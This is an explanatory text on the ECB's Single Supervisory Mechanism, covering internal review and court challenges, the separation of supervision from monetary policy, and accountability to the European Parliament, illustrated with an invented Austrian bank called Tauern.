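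A smaller steering committee prepares the Board's meetings but cannot take decisions. It has eight members: the chair, the vice-chair, one ECB representative and five national members who serve for a year. Germany and France take turns in one national seat, and Spain, Italy and the Netherlands take turns in another. When the committee discusses an individual bank, it must invite the member from that bank's country.

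### A review inside the ECB

If Tauern thinks the decision is wrong, it can ask the Administrative Board of Review to examine it or go straight to court. The Board has five members and two alternates. The Governing Council appoints them for five years after a public call for candidates. They may not be current staff of the ECB or of a national supervisor, and nobody may give them instructions.

A review proceeds as follows:

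1. Tauern files a written request within one month of receiving the decision.
2. The panel decides whether the request is admissible, and then examines only the grounds that Tauern has raised. It can hold a hearing, at which the bank and the ECB both speak.
3. Within two months of receiving the complete request, the panel gives its opinion on whether the decision complies with the SSM Regulation.
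4. The Supervisory Board has to take the opinion into account, but does not have to follow it. It drafts a new decision that repeats, changes or cancels the old one.
5. The new draft goes to the Governing Council, which again has up to ten working days to object.

Tauern has to obey the original decision in the meantime, but the Governing Council can suspend it on the panel's proposal if applying it immediately could cause irreparable damage. The panel has proposed a suspension only once, in 2020.

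The panel is independent in law but close to the people whose work it reviews. The secretary of the Supervisory Board is also the panel's secretary, and the ECB provides its legal support. The ban on supervisory staff serving on the panel covers only current staff. Two of the five members in 2025, Pentti Hakkarainen and Edouard Fernandez-Bollo, had previously sat on the Supervisory Board as ECB representatives. They know better than most outsiders how supervisory decisions are made, but a bank could reasonably wonder how readily they would find fault with one.

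Adding up the ECB's yearly figures from 2014 to 2025 gives 44 opinions.

| The panel's conclusion | 2014–2019 | 2020–2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the decision with an identical one | 13 | 11 | 24 |
| Amend the decision or improve its reasoning | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Cancel the decision and adopt a new one | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cancel the decision | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Request inadmissible | 5 | 3 | 8 |
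| Total | 28 | 16 | 44 |

Applicants withdrew another eight requests. The panel examined 36 requests on their merits and proposed some change in 12 of them. The share fell from 10 of 23 in the first six years to 2 of 13 in the next six. In 2025 the panel sided with the ECB in all five cases, three of which concerned sanctions and enforcement.

The fall could mean that the ECB has learned to write decisions that comply with the law, that the panel has become more deferential, or that banks have brought weaker cases. With so few cases, it could also be chance. The ECB's categories also combine results that are very different for the bank. An amended decision may reduce Tauern's requirement, while improved reasoning leaves the requirement in place and makes it harder to challenge in court. The figures also cover only what the panel proposed, not what the Supervisory Board did afterwards.

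Most ECB decisions give the bank what it asked for, such as approval of a new director, so five opinions against 2,549 decisions also don't show that banks accept 99.8% of what the ECB does. A bank that objects may still prefer not to start a dispute with a supervisor it will deal with for decades. The panel's hearings are closed to outsiders, and its chair has promoted it as a "pragmatic and discreet" route, which may appeal to such banks. The panel met 35 times in 2025, which suggests that it takes its few cases seriously.

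### Which court, when two authorities were involved

A bank has about two months to challenge an ECB decision in the EU's General Court, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. As a rule, EU courts review what EU institutions do, and national courts review what national authorities do. Cuomo argues that this division suits a system in which EU and national authorities work separately, but in the SSM they often produce a decision together.

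A long dispute over the Italian bank Banca Mediolanum tested the rule. Silvio Berlusconi's holding company, Fininvest, owned about 30% of the Mediolanum group. After Berlusconi's conviction for tax fraud, Italy's central bank concluded that Fininvest was not a suitable owner of such a large stake and proposed that the ECB refuse approval. The ECB did so in October 2016. Fininvest and Berlusconi challenged the ECB's decision in the General Court. They also challenged the Italian proposal in Italy's highest administrative court, arguing that the proposal contradicted an earlier judgment in their favour.

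In *Berlusconi and Fininvest* (2018), the Court of Justice ruled that only the EU courts could review the Italian proposal, because the ECB had the final say and the proposal was merely a step towards its decision. The EU courts had to examine any error in the proposal when they reviewed that decision. If Italian courts could also review the proposal, Cuomo explains, one could strike it down while the EU courts upheld the decision based on it.

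Under the ruling, if the ECB followed a flawed Austrian proposal and refused to let Tauern buy another bank, Tauern would have to sue in Luxembourg. It would fight one case instead of two, but EU judges may have to rule on mistakes under national law, which they know less well than the judges in Vienna do.

In the Mediolanum case, the General Court dismissed the challenge in 2022, but the Court of Justice annulled the ECB's decision in September 2024 because Fininvest had not made a new acquisition that the ECB could oppose. The annulment came almost eight years after the ECB's refusal and the year after Berlusconi died.

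Cuomo considers it unclear how far the principles of the Berlusconi case apply to fines that a national supervisor imposes after the ECB asks it to open proceedings. If the Austrian supervisor fined Tauern after such a request, the final decision would be national. Both of the €15 million fines in 2025 came about in this way. The Advocate General in the Berlusconi case suggested that national courts should review a final national decision, but ask the Court of Justice for a ruling if the bank disputes the validity of the ECB act behind it.

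### Who may sue

Tauern can challenge a decision the ECB addressed to it. Anyone else has to show that the decision concerns them directly and individually, which is difficult. The case of Trasta Komercbanka, a small Latvian bank, showed how much this restriction matters when a bank loses its licence.

The ECB withdrew the bank's licence in March 2016, on a proposal from the Latvian supervisor. A Latvian court then put the bank into liquidation. The liquidator took over from the old managers and dismissed the lawyer they had hired to sue the ECB. Some shareholders had also sued. In 2017 the General Court held that the bank's own case could not continue without a lawyer authorised to act for the bank, but it allowed the shareholders' case to continue.

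The Court of Justice reversed both conclusions in November 2019. The Latvian supervisor had proposed both the liquidator's appointment and the withdrawal of the licence, so the liquidator could hardly be expected to challenge the withdrawal. The bank therefore had to be able to continue its case through the lawyer its former management had chosen. The shareholders could not sue, because the ECB's decision withdrew the bank's licence but did not change their legal rights as shareholders. Their shares might well be worthless, but the court treated that as an economic effect rather than a legal one.

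This stops the supervisor from ending a lawsuit by closing the bank that brought it. But it leaves shareholders dependent on the bank's former managers, whose interests may differ from theirs. Depositors and competitors will usually find it even harder to bring a case.

### How closely judges examine the ECB's judgement

Deciding whether Tauern needs half a percentage point more capital involves estimates that judges are poorly placed to make. The EU courts therefore give the ECB broad discretion in complex technical assessments and intervene only if it has made a manifest error. They still check that the ECB got the facts right, considered all the relevant evidence, and drew conclusions the evidence can support. They also check whether it interpreted the law correctly, heard the bank, and gave adequate reasons.

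A dispute about French savings accounts shows what limits the courts set. French banks must transfer part of the deposits in certain regulated accounts to the Caisse des Dépôts, a public financial institution. EU law allowed the supervisor to leave the resulting claims on the Caisse out of the leverage ratio, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets, without weighting them for risk. Six banks asked the ECB to do this, and it refused.

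In July 2018 the General Court annulled all six refusals. Part of the ECB's reasoning would have made the exception almost impossible to use, although legislators had evidently meant it to have some effect. The ECB had also relied on the risk that depositors would withdraw their money faster than the banks could get it back from the Caisse, without examining closely enough how these accounts behaved.

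Crédit Agricole, one of the six, had asked on behalf of its whole group. The ECB reconsidered and let the group's subsidiary Crédit Lyonnais leave out only about two-thirds of its claims. Crédit Lyonnais sued and won in the General Court in 2021. This time the Court of Justice overturned the judgment, in May 2023, because the General Court had replaced the ECB's assessment of the risk with its own. Judges could only require the ECB to redo an inadequate analysis.

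A lawsuit by Tauern is therefore most promising if the ECB has misread the inspection report, ignored valuations that the bank submitted, or relied on an objection it never disclosed. An argument that 2.5% would have been more sensible than 2.8% is likely to fail. The requirement also stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court suspends it, so Tauern would normally have to find the extra €300 million of capital long before the judges rule.

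## Keeping supervision apart from monetary policy

The Governing Council spends most of its time on monetary policy, but it can also block a draft supervisory decision. Supervision and monetary policy can conflict, so Article 25 of the SSM Regulation sets out the separation principle, which requires the ECB to carry them out separately. Neither may determine or interfere with the other. Economists disagree about whether a central bank should do both jobs.

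### Should a central bank supervise banks?

Suppose inflation is high and the central bank wants to raise interest rates by two percentage points. New government bonds would then pay more than old ones, so the price of old bonds with five years left would fall by roughly 10%. The invented bank from the first section owns €20 billion of government bonds. If it had to sell them after such a fall, it would lose €2 billion, and its capital ratio would drop from 10% to 6.7%.

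A central bank that also supervises banks has a reason to hesitate before raising interest rates. If a bank gets into trouble, people will ask why the supervisor let it take such risks with so little capital. The central bank could put off that question by raising rates less than inflation requires, or by lending to a bank that ought to close. If the bank fails anyway, the public may also trust the central bank less to control inflation. Supervision can suffer too, because a central bank that wants more lending in a recession may be slow to make banks admit their bad loans.

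The main argument for combining the two jobs is that supervisors learn things that are useful for setting interest rates. Peek, Rosengren and Tootell (1999), in *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?*, found that the confidential ratings American supervisors give to banks could have improved forecasts of inflation and unemployment. Banks under pressure cut lending before the effects appear in economic statistics, and supervisors can see the pressure building.

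A central bank also needs to act fast in a crisis. It should lend to banks that are short of cash but not to insolvent ones, a rule that goes back to the 19th-century writer Walter Bagehot. It may have only a weekend to tell which kind a bank is, which is easier if its own staff already know the bank's finances.

*United in Diversity?* (Goldmann, 2018) draws on a 1995 article by the economists Charles Goodhart and Dirk Schoenmaker to explain why some countries had their central bank supervise banks and others did not. A central bank that rescued banks by lending to them needed to know their condition, so it tended to supervise them. In countries where the finance ministry usually paid for rescues, such as Germany, a separate authority tended to supervise banks.

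Separation became more popular from the 1970s and especially in the 1990s. Independent central banks had brought inflation down by concentrating on it, and many economists thought each policy goal should have its own institution and instrument. Deposit insurance and a large market for loans between banks also seemed to make emergency lending less important.

The 2008 crisis weakened the case for separating supervision from monetary policy. Low interest rates had encouraged banks to take more risk, and once banks were short of capital, cutting rates did less to revive lending. Britain moved supervision back into its central bank. Germany still insisted on separation when governments designed the SSM, so they compromised by putting both jobs in the ECB with barriers between them.

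Research has not settled whether the two roles conflict, but there is evidence that they do. Ioannidou (2005), in *Does Monetary Policy Affect the Central Bank's Role in Bank Supervision?*, compared the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, with two federal supervisors that don't set interest rates. When the Federal Reserve raised rates, it became less strict with banks, perhaps to compensate them for the extra pressure, but the other two supervisors did not.

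### Separate staff and separate meetings

Article 25 requires the ECB's supervisory staff to be separate from staff with other tasks and to have their own reporting lines. Supervisors report to the chair and vice-chair of the Supervisory Board on the substance of their work, and to the Executive Board on organisation, personnel and administration. All six members of the Executive Board also sit on the Governing Council, and one of them is the vice-chair of the Supervisory Board, so the two lines of authority meet just below the top of the ECB.

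The Governing Council must also hold separate meetings, with separate agendas, for supervision and monetary policy. This keeps a discussion of one bank's capital from turning into a discussion of interest rates. But the same people attend both, so a governor who learns on Tuesday that several large banks are weak will still know it when the Council votes on rates on Thursday.

The separation is looser still for macroprudential measures, which aim to protect the whole financial system rather than one bank. For example, a national authority can make all banks in its country hold more capital during a lending boom, and the ECB can require more than the national authority did. These measures are the supervisory tool closest to monetary policy, because they affect the supply of credit much as an interest rate does. They are also the tool over which the Governing Council has the most influence.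 It can amend a proposal from the Supervisory Board, ask for one, or act without one, none of which it can do when it decides on a single bank. The two bodies also discuss these measures in a joint forum.

Article 25 binds only the ECB. National central banks that supervise banks may organise supervision and monetary policy differently, although their governors vote on euro area interest rates.

Some ECB departments, including IT, personnel, communications, internal audit and the legal service, work for both supervision and monetary policy. According to the ECB, these shared services accounted for €250.8 million, or 47%, of the cost of supervision in 2020. That share is a poor measure of influence, since much of it paid for things like offices and computers, which create no obvious conflict.

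The legal service is a harder case because its advice can affect what the ECB decides. A dedicated division handles supervisory law and reports to the vice-chair of the Supervisory Board. But in the early years, other divisions, which reported to a member of the Executive Board, also answered some questions about the SSM Regulation and EU banking law. The European Court of Auditors and several national supervisors were concerned about conflicts of interest. One national supervisor wanted a separate legal department even if it cost more. Nobody produced an example of the arrangement distorting legal advice, but such distortion would be hard to detect from outside.

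### What information may pass

In September 2014 the ECB adopted Decision ECB/2014/39, which set conditions for sharing confidential information between supervision and monetary policy. The ECB did not ban sharing completely because that would have removed the main benefit of combining the two jobs. The conditions become stricter as the information reveals more about a particular bank or about what supervisors think of it.

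| Information | Conditions for sharing |
|---|---|
| Banks' standard reports on capital and finances, without names | Request and need to know |
| Confidential totals that reveal no single bank and no decision in preparation | Request and need to know |
| The same standard reports with banks' names, and other raw data | Request, need to know and Executive Board approval |
| Assessments and policy recommendations | Request, need to know and express Executive Board authorisation |
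| Information relevant to an emergency | Sharing without delay |

Only information that isn't confidential passes freely between supervision and monetary policy. Except in an emergency, a side that wants any other information has to show a "need to know", meaning that it needs the information for one of the ECB's legal tasks. The ECB interprets the test generously for documents in its "confidential" class, so that staff can see what is relevant to their work and take over from colleagues without delay. The "secret" class has a stricter test and requires approval from a senior manager.

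For example, an economist in monetary policy may want to know whether higher interest rates will make banks cut lending. The economist can ask the supervisors for the capital ratios of all significant banks, with the names removed. The economist needs the Executive Board's approval to learn which ratio belongs to Tauern, the invented Austrian bank, and its express authorisation to see the joint supervisory team's opinion that Tauern overvalues its property. The same conditions apply when a supervisor wants confidential assessments from the monetary policy staff.

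Removing banks' names may not hide their identities, because there are only about 110 significant banks. An economist who knows a bank's rough size and where it lends could often guess which one it is.

When the Executive Board's approval isn't required, the side that owns the information decides whether to share it. If the two sides disagree, the Board decides. The Board doesn't have to approve every transfer individually. The ECB reports that in 2025 its departments exchanged named data and assessments under a framework that the Board approves and periodically reviews. This avoids a case-by-case procedure that could hold up routine work, but it leaves the Board's six members, who vote on interest rates, to decide how much their economists can learn from the supervisors.

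When the ECB's supervisory and monetary policy sides share information, the side that receives it must analyse it independently and in line with its own objective. Outsiders can check whether the ECB has this rule, but it is hard for them to tell whether an economist who reads a supervisor's assessment forms an independent view.

### The emergency clause

Article 8 of the decision suspends the normal conditions in an emergency, such as market turmoil that could threaten financial stability. Each side must then immediately give the other any confidential information relevant to its tasks in that emergency.

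The ECB has used this clause several times. It activated the clause in February 2022 to share data on how Russia's invasion of Ukraine was affecting banks. In May 2023, after bank failures in the United States and the collapse of Credit Suisse, the Executive Board used it again because of the state of the markets, then reviewed and extended that authorisation monthly until the end of June. The Ukraine authorisation was still in force when the ECB reported on 2023, so at least one exception to the normal rules applied continuously from February 2022 to the end of 2023. A separate exemption for data collected during the pandemic ended only in October 2023.

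In 2025 the ECB activated the clause again, for a limited time, because of geopolitical tensions. It did not specify in its annual report which data the two sides exchanged or for how long.

These uses are lawful, and a central bank that ignored what its own supervisors knew about a war's effect on banks would be hard to defend. But the barrier is lifted when interest rates and the condition of banks affect each other most, which is also when conflicts between the two jobs are most likely. It therefore gives more protection in calm years, when it is needed less. A fixed end date limits the damage, but the Ukraine authorisation shows that an emergency can last for years.

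### A panel with no cases

If the Governing Council objects to a supervisory draft, the Mediation Panel can try to resolve the disagreement. Each participating country chooses one panel member from the Governing Council or the Supervisory Board. The vice-chair of the Supervisory Board chairs the panel without being a member, and is supposed to help balance its membership between the two bodies.

Suppose the Governing Council objects to a higher capital requirement for Tauern because it fears the bank would cut lending in a recession. The Austrian supervisor disagrees and wants mediation.

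1. Within five working days of receiving the objection, the Austrian supervisor asks the Supervisory Board to request mediation.
2. The Supervisory Board files the request within ten working days of the objection.
3. The panel sets up a committee made up of the chair and four members, none of them from Austria. The committee prepares a draft opinion.
4. Within 20 working days of the request, the panel adopts its opinion by simple majority.
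5. The Supervisory Board considers the opinion and may submit a new draft within ten working days.

This could take eight weeks, and the Governing Council then has up to two more weeks to consider the new draft. The chair can shorten the panel's deadlines in urgent cases. Tauern cannot request mediation. The panel's opinion can put pressure on the Governing Council to justify an objection, but it binds neither the Council nor the Supervisory Board.

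The panel appears never to have had a case. By 2017 the Governing Council had adopted more than 3,000 supervisory decisions without objecting to any draft, so the panel had nothing to mediate. The ECB's annual reports for 2023 and 2025 both state that the panel did not need to intervene and that separation at the level of decisions "did not raise concerns".

The ECB's account is probably accurate but incomplete. If the Council never objects to a draft, it has not openly used its veto to make supervision serve monetary policy. But the panel would never hear of a disagreement that the Supervisory Board had avoided by adjusting its draft in advance, so the lack of cases doesn't prove that the separation is real.

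### How strict is the law?

Goldmann doubts that the legal separation is as strict as it looks. The ECB's main monetary objective is stable prices, which it can hardly achieve if banks are collapsing. Goldmann concludes that the treaties allow the ECB to consider the condition of banks when it sets monetary policy. Supervisors may likewise consider how their decisions affect monetary policy, as long as this remains proportionate to their supervisory objective.

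This is hard to reconcile with Article 25, under which monetary policy may not determine supervision. Reconciling them requires distinguishing between considering a goal and being governed by it. On Goldmann's reading, if two measures would make a bank equally safe, supervisors could choose the one that disrupts lending less, but they could not leave the bank unsafe because the Governing Council wants more lending. The distinction is clear in principle, but a supervisor who chooses 2.5% over 2.8% can usually find a supervisory reason for it.

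Goldmann's broader criticism is that governments wrote into law a firm commitment that may not survive changing economic conditions. If the law cannot keep supervision and monetary policy apart, the ECB makes political choices between them. Goldmann argues that the ECB then needs more democratic legitimacy than an institution that only applies technical expertise.

### Emergency lending to Greek banks in 2015

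The two jobs overlapped within months of the SSM's start. Greece's new government was negotiating with its creditors, and depositors were withdrawing money because they feared the country might leave the euro. On 4 February 2015 the Governing Council stopped accepting Greek government bonds as security for ordinary ECB loans, because it could no longer assume the negotiations would succeed. Greek banks came to depend heavily on emergency liquidity assistance.

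Under this arrangement, a national central bank lends at its own risk to a bank that is solvent but short of cash. The Governing Council can vote by a two-thirds majority to restrict the lending if it interferes with the tasks of the euro area's central banks. In practice, the Council set a ceiling on how much the Bank of Greece could lend and reviewed it regularly.

The ECB had just become the banks' supervisor, so it had to judge whether they were solvent. The Bank of Greece could keep making emergency loans to them only while the ECB considered them solvent. Without those loans, the banks would have closed, and Greece might have had to issue its own currency. The ECB's supervisors maintained that the banks were solvent, although much of their capital consisted of tax claims on a government that was itself close to default.

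On 27 June the government announced a referendum on the creditors' terms. The next day the Governing Council left the ceiling at about €89 billion, too little to cover further withdrawals. Greece closed its banks and limited cash withdrawals to €60 a day. On 16 July, after the government had reached an outline agreement with its creditors, the Council raised the ceiling by €900 million. The banks reopened on 20 July.

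Critics suspected improper influence in both directions. Some northern Europeans thought the ECB called the banks solvent to avoid responsibility for pushing Greece out of the euro. Many Greeks thought it used the ceiling to force their government to accept the creditors' terms. The dates prove neither suspicion. The Council's decisions clearly followed the negotiations rather than a new examination of the banks. But the negotiations also affected the banks' condition, because the government's ability to pay determined the value of the bonds and tax claims they held and of much of the collateral they pledged for the loans.

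Later that year, the ECB examined the four largest Greek banks and found that they would be €14.4 billion short of capital in a severe downturn. This doesn't prove that they had been insolvent in June, because the bank closures and withdrawal limits had since damaged the economy, and a bank that would run short of capital in a downturn may still be solvent. Showing that monetary concerns changed the supervisors' verdict would require their internal assessments from before and after the Council's discussions.

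The supervisors also took a step of their own. In March 2015 the ECB reportedly barred Greek banks from buying more of their government's short-term debt. This was a sensible limit on lending to a borrower that might default. It also kept central bank money from reaching the government through the banks, and the EU treaties forbid central banks to finance governments. Either reason alone could explain the order.

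### The dividend request of 2020

During the pandemic, supervision and monetary policy worked towards the same goal. On 18 March 2020 the Governing Council announced a new €750 billion bond-buying programme. The ECB also relaxed its rules on what banks could offer as security and gave them new long-term loans. The economy shrank by 6.6% that year, and the ECB wanted banks to keep lending.

Nine days after the announcement, the ECB asked banks not to pay dividends until at least October. It extended the request in July and relaxed it in December. The ECB estimated that the request kept almost €30 billion in the banks. The request was a non-binding recommendation, but the ECB's power to restrict dividends gave banks a good reason to comply.

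If Tauern kept €300 million that it had planned to pay out, it would have that much more to absorb losses. It could also support about €3 billion of new business loans at a capital ratio of 10%. The first effect matters to a supervisor and the second to a central bank that is trying to revive the economy. The ECB openly gave both reasons for its request.

From December, according to the ECB, dividends were to stay below 15% of a bank's combined profits for 2019 and 2020, and reduce its CET1 ratio by no more than 0.2 percentage points. If Tauern had earned €1 billion over the two years, the profit limit would allow €150 million. Its risk-weighted assets are €60 billion, so the capital limit would allow only €120 million, and the lower figure would apply. A limit based on each bank's capital looks more like the work of supervisors than of people concerned only with total lending.

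Two other facts weaken the suspicion that monetary policy lay behind the request. The ECB had already issued a recommendation on dividends in January, before the pandemic reached Europe, so dividends were a normal subject for its supervisors. At the end of March, the European Banking Authority, which sets no interest rates, also urged banks to hold back dividends, so a supervisor without monetary tasks could evidently reach the same conclusion. The ECB's supervisors may still not have reached it independently, since the same Governing Council adopted both the bond purchases and the recommendation.

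Monetary policy did openly influence a supervisory decision later that year. When the ECB buys bonds, banks end up with more money on deposit at central banks. These deposits are safe, but they count as assets and so lower the leverage ratio. A bank with €5 billion of capital and €100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 5%. If it receives another €10 billion in deposits, the ratio falls to 4.5%, and the bank may become reluctant to take more. In September 2020 the ECB let banks temporarily leave such deposits out of the calculation. EU legislators had allowed this relief to make monetary policy easier to carry out. At least in this case, the law required supervisors to consider monetary policy, which Goldmann thinks they may generally do.

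Better evidence of hidden influence would come from a period when the two jobs conflicted. Between July 2022 and September 2023 the ECB raised its main deposit rate from −0.5% to 4%, which reduced the value of banks' bonds but increased their income from lending. Capital requirements ended up at about their pre-pandemic level, so there is no obvious sign that supervisors lowered them to compensate banks. Supervisors could still have been more lenient about deadlines or bad loans.

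Ioannidou could compare the Federal Reserve with supervisors that had no monetary role. The ECB supervises all significant banks in the euro area, so researchers would have to compare them with the smaller banks under national supervisors. That comparison would be less convincing, because many of those supervisors are also central banks.

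## Accountability to the European Parliament and the auditors

The European Parliament questions the ECB, mostly in public, to find out whether it supervises banks well, and the European Court of Auditors examines how efficiently the ECB works. Neither can change a supervisory decision. Judges can annul a decision that breaks the law, but they don't assess how well the ECB supervises banks.

### Accountability without control

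Article 20 of the SSM Regulation makes the ECB accountable to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which means it has to explain its supervisory decisions afterwards and answer questions about them. Neither body controls those decisions, because Article 19 forbids the ECB to take instructions from them or from any other public or private body.

Suppose the ECB plans to raise the capital requirement of Tauern, the invented Austrian bank, and Tauern warns that it will have to lend less to Austrian firms. Austrian members of Parliament would have a reason to want a lower requirement. If Parliament could give the ECB orders, they could offer Italian or Portuguese members their support on another bank in exchange for votes on Tauern. Governments moved supervision to the ECB partly to avoid this kind of pressure.

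The ban on instructions leaves Parliament in a weak position. *Towards a Meaningful Prudential Supervision Dialogue in the Euro Area* (Amtenbrink and Markakis, 2017) argues that real accountability requires a clear standard for judging an agency, information about its work and a way to act on the judgement.

The standard for judging the ECB's supervision is vague. The SSM Regulation asks the ECB to contribute to the safety and soundness of banks and the stability of the financial system. Parliament can judge monetary policy by comparing inflation with the ECB's 2% target, but there is no such number for the soundness of banks. Even a bank failure is weak evidence of poor supervision, because supervisors are not supposed to prevent every failure.

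Parliament also has few ways to act on its judgement. It can't amend the SSM Regulation, because the Council only has to consult it on changes. It can't cut the budget for supervision, which banks fund through fees. It does help write the capital rules that the ECB enforces, but changing them is slow and affects every bank in the EU.

### What the ECB owes Parliament

The *Interinstitutional Agreement between the European Parliament and the European Central Bank* (2013) turns the general duty in Article 20 into specific ones. Most of them concern Parliament's Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs and the chair of the Supervisory Board.

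| Tool | What the ECB has to do |
|---|---|
| Annual report | Report on supervision, staffing, fees, budget and the separation from monetary policy, and present the report at a public hearing |
| Public hearings | Send the chair to two regular hearings a year; the committee can also invite the chair to extra ones |
| Confidential talks | Send the chair to meet the committee's leaders in private, if they request it in writing and give reasons |
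| Written questions | Reply within five weeks |
| Supervisory Board meetings | Give the committee a "comprehensive and meaningful record", with an annotated list of decisions |
| Inquiries | Help any committee of inquiry that Parliament sets up |
| New ECB rules | Send the committee the draft before the public consultation begins |

Only the committee's chair and vice-chairs and the chair of the Supervisory Board may attend the confidential talks, and each side may bring two staff members. Nobody may take minutes or speak to the press, and every participant signs a promise of secrecy each time. Maricut-Akbik (2018) noted in *Holding the Supervisor to Account* that nobody had yet used this procedure.

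Less formal closed meetings are common. The chair meets representatives of the political groups before public hearings, and people familiar with these meetings described them to researchers as much more confrontational than the hearings. Between 2019 and 2024 the chair also attended 12 closed meetings with the committee's working group on the banking union, according to *The ECB's accountability to the European Parliament 2019-2024* (Dreher, Hernborg and colleagues, 2024).

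Accounts differ on how much members of the European Parliament can read. Amtenbrink and Markakis heard of a "secret room" where members could consult confidential documents, including supervisory reports. According to Maricut-Akbik, members see a non-confidential version of the records of Supervisory Board meetings.

A committee of inquiry could go further, because it investigates alleged breaches of EU law or maladministration and the ECB has to cooperate with it. But anyone who receives confidential information this way must keep it as secret as the ECB's supervisors do. Parliament could therefore publish its conclusions about a bank, but perhaps not the evidence for them.

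### Finance ministers and national parliaments

The ECB also reports to the Eurogroup, an informal group of euro area finance ministers, which can question the chair in person or in writing. Ministers from countries that take part in the SSM without using the euro join these discussions.

Fromage, in *Democratic Accountability in the Banking Union*, thinks the Council should have had this role instead of the Eurogroup, which is not an EU institution and has looser transparency rules. Fromage acknowledges that the choice had a practical basis, because the Eurogroup could easily admit ministers from participating countries outside the euro, while a Council limited to the SSM's members would have been harder to arrange. That reason does not currently apply, because Bulgaria, the last such country, has adopted the euro.

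The discussions are private, although the public can now read some of the preparatory material. The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), published for the chair's meeting with the Eurogroup on 9 November, covers the condition of the banks, artificial intelligence and the effects of geopolitical conflict on borrowers. It is still labelled "ECB-RESTRICTED" and doesn't include the ministers' questions. Ministers have strong reasons to ask about individual banks, since their budgets may have to pay for a rescue, but the public can't tell whether they press for tougher supervision or for leniency.

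National parliaments may send the ECB written questions, comment on its annual report and invite the chair to an exchange of views. Fromage found that they rarely use these rights and that most of their questions came from members of the German Bundestag. The Bundestag has a tradition of written questions. It could also hold Germany's finance ministry responsible for BaFin, the German supervisor, so it had more oversight to lose when supervision of large banks moved to the ECB. National supervisors still answer to their own parliaments under national law.

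### Choosing and removing the chair

Parliament has more power over who leads supervision than over how that person supervises. When the post of chair becomes vacant, the procedure is as follows:

1. The ECB tells the committee its selection criteria two weeks before it advertises the post, and later describes the pool of applicants.
2. It gives the committee a shortlist of at least two candidates, at least three weeks before it proposes one of them.
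3. The committee has a week to send questions about the shortlist, and the ECB has two weeks to answer.
4. The ECB proposes one candidate, who appears at a public hearing.
5. The committee votes, and then the full Parliament.
6. If Parliament approves, the Council makes the appointment.

If Parliament rejects the candidate, the ECB can choose another applicant or advertise the post again. Parliament therefore has a veto but cannot choose the candidate itself. It still has more power over this appointment than it has in monetary policy, where governments only need to consult it before they appoint the ECB's president.

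In 2023, the ECB's shortlist for chair of the Supervisory Board consisted of Claudia Buch, vice-president of Germany's central bank, and Margarita Delgado, deputy governor of Spain's. Parliament's economic affairs committee reportedly preferred Delgado, but the ECB proposed Buch in September. Parliament approved her, and she took office in January 2024.

Parliament could have insisted, but only by rejecting a candidate it had no strong reason to consider unqualified. A rejection would also have left the post open for longer without guaranteeing it to Delgado. The veto is therefore better for stopping a bad candidate than for choosing between two good ones. It may also influence whom the ECB shortlists, which would be hard to see from outside.

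Removing a chair is harder. The ECB has to propose it, and Parliament has to approve. The SSM Regulation allows removal only if the chair no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct. Parliament or the Council can tell the ECB that it believes one of these grounds applies, and the ECB then has four weeks to respond in writing.

Researchers disagree about whether Parliament could use the dismissal procedure against a chair who supervises badly. Maricut-Akbik (2022), in *Overseeing the European Central Bank in Banking Supervision*, lists poor performance among the possible grounds. Amtenbrink and Markakis conclude that the procedure cannot in principle be used to punish bad performance, a reading that fits the legal text better. A chair who had misjudged several large banks would probably still meet the formal conditions for the job. The ban on dismissal for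 poor results protects chairs who were too lenient as well as those whose tough decisions politicians dislike.

### Hearings continue, letters decline

In 2025 the chair attended three regular hearings, and the ECB published six written answers to members of Parliament. Buch appeared before the committee again on 1 December 2026.

Members write to the ECB much less than they used to. According to Maricut-Akbik, they sent 150 letters with questions about supervision between October 2013 and April 2018, or about 33 a year. The ECB counted 51 in the parliamentary term from 2019 to 2024, about ten a year. The number of hearings barely changed, from 13 in the earlier period to 15 in the later one, because the two institutions schedule most of them in advance.

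Fromage suggests that interest faded as the SSM became familiar and no new banking crisis broke out in the euro area. Sven Giegold, a German member who had asked many questions, also left Parliament. One member can change these figures considerably. In 2016, 12 of the 50 letters from members came from Nuno Melo of Portugal and concerned a single bank, Banif. So the decline could mean that members trust the ECB more, that they have learned how little it can tell them, or that a few persistent members have left.

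A hearing is a poor place to examine a complicated decision. It lasts 90 to 120 minutes and has about 28 questions on average, so each question and its answer get at most about four minutes, and less after the chair's opening statement. Speaking time depends on the size of the political group, and members do little to coordinate their questions. In the early years, the two smaller left-wing groups sent the most letters, partly because they had little time to speak.

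### What members ask

Maricut-Akbik studied all 283 letters and 13 public hearings that could be found from the SSM's first four and a half years, divided them into 706 questions, and classified each question by what the member wanted from the ECB.

| What the member asked for | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 296 | 42% |
| Reasons for a decision or for the ECB's conduct | 216 | 31% |
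| The ECB's opinion on policy, such as a draft law | 111 | 16% |
| A change in a decision or in conduct | 73 | 10% |
| Sanctions against those responsible | 10 | 1% |

At hearings, 22% of the questions asked for the ECB's opinion on policy. These questions don't hold the ECB to account, because they concern future laws rather than its past work. An ECB official objected to the suggestion that this time was wasted, arguing that Parliament benefits from the ECB's advice on financial laws. That is a fair point, but members could get this advice at a separate meeting and keep the hearings for supervision.

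Amtenbrink and Markakis watched recordings of the 11 hearings held by then and assessed the discussion instead of counting types of questions. They found members well informed and willing to repeat a question that the chair had not answered properly. But members rarely asked whether the ECB was achieving its objectives. They asked about the condition of the banks, often those in their own country, and their questions became sharper when a bank had just run into trouble.

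Individual banks were the most common subject in Maricut-Akbik's study too, coming up in about 39% of all questions and about half of those sent by letter. But in the ECB's own count for 2019 to 2024, only 17% of the questions in letters concerned individual banks. At hearings, members asked mostly about EU policy and the banking union (33%), risks to financial stability (28%) and supervisory practices (21%).

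Part of this change is probably real, because the earlier period included the failure of Spain's Banco Popular and the troubles of several Italian and Portuguese banks, while the later one was dominated by the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and the market turmoil of 2023. But the two studies used different categories. Another 43% of the questions in the ECB's count of letters concerned past supervisory decisions, and some of those may well have been about particular banks. The methods differed too. Maricut-Akbik classified questions by hand and could give one question two subjects, while the ECB used a language model and weighted the results by letter. So the finding that members ask mostly about single banks is well supported for the early years but doubtful for the later ones.

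### What secrecy prevents

EU law generally allows supervisors to disclose confidential information only in summary form, so that nobody can identify individual banks. If the ECB told Parliament that Tauern had overvalued its property, depositors might withdraw their money before the bank could raise new capital, and competitors could exploit the information.

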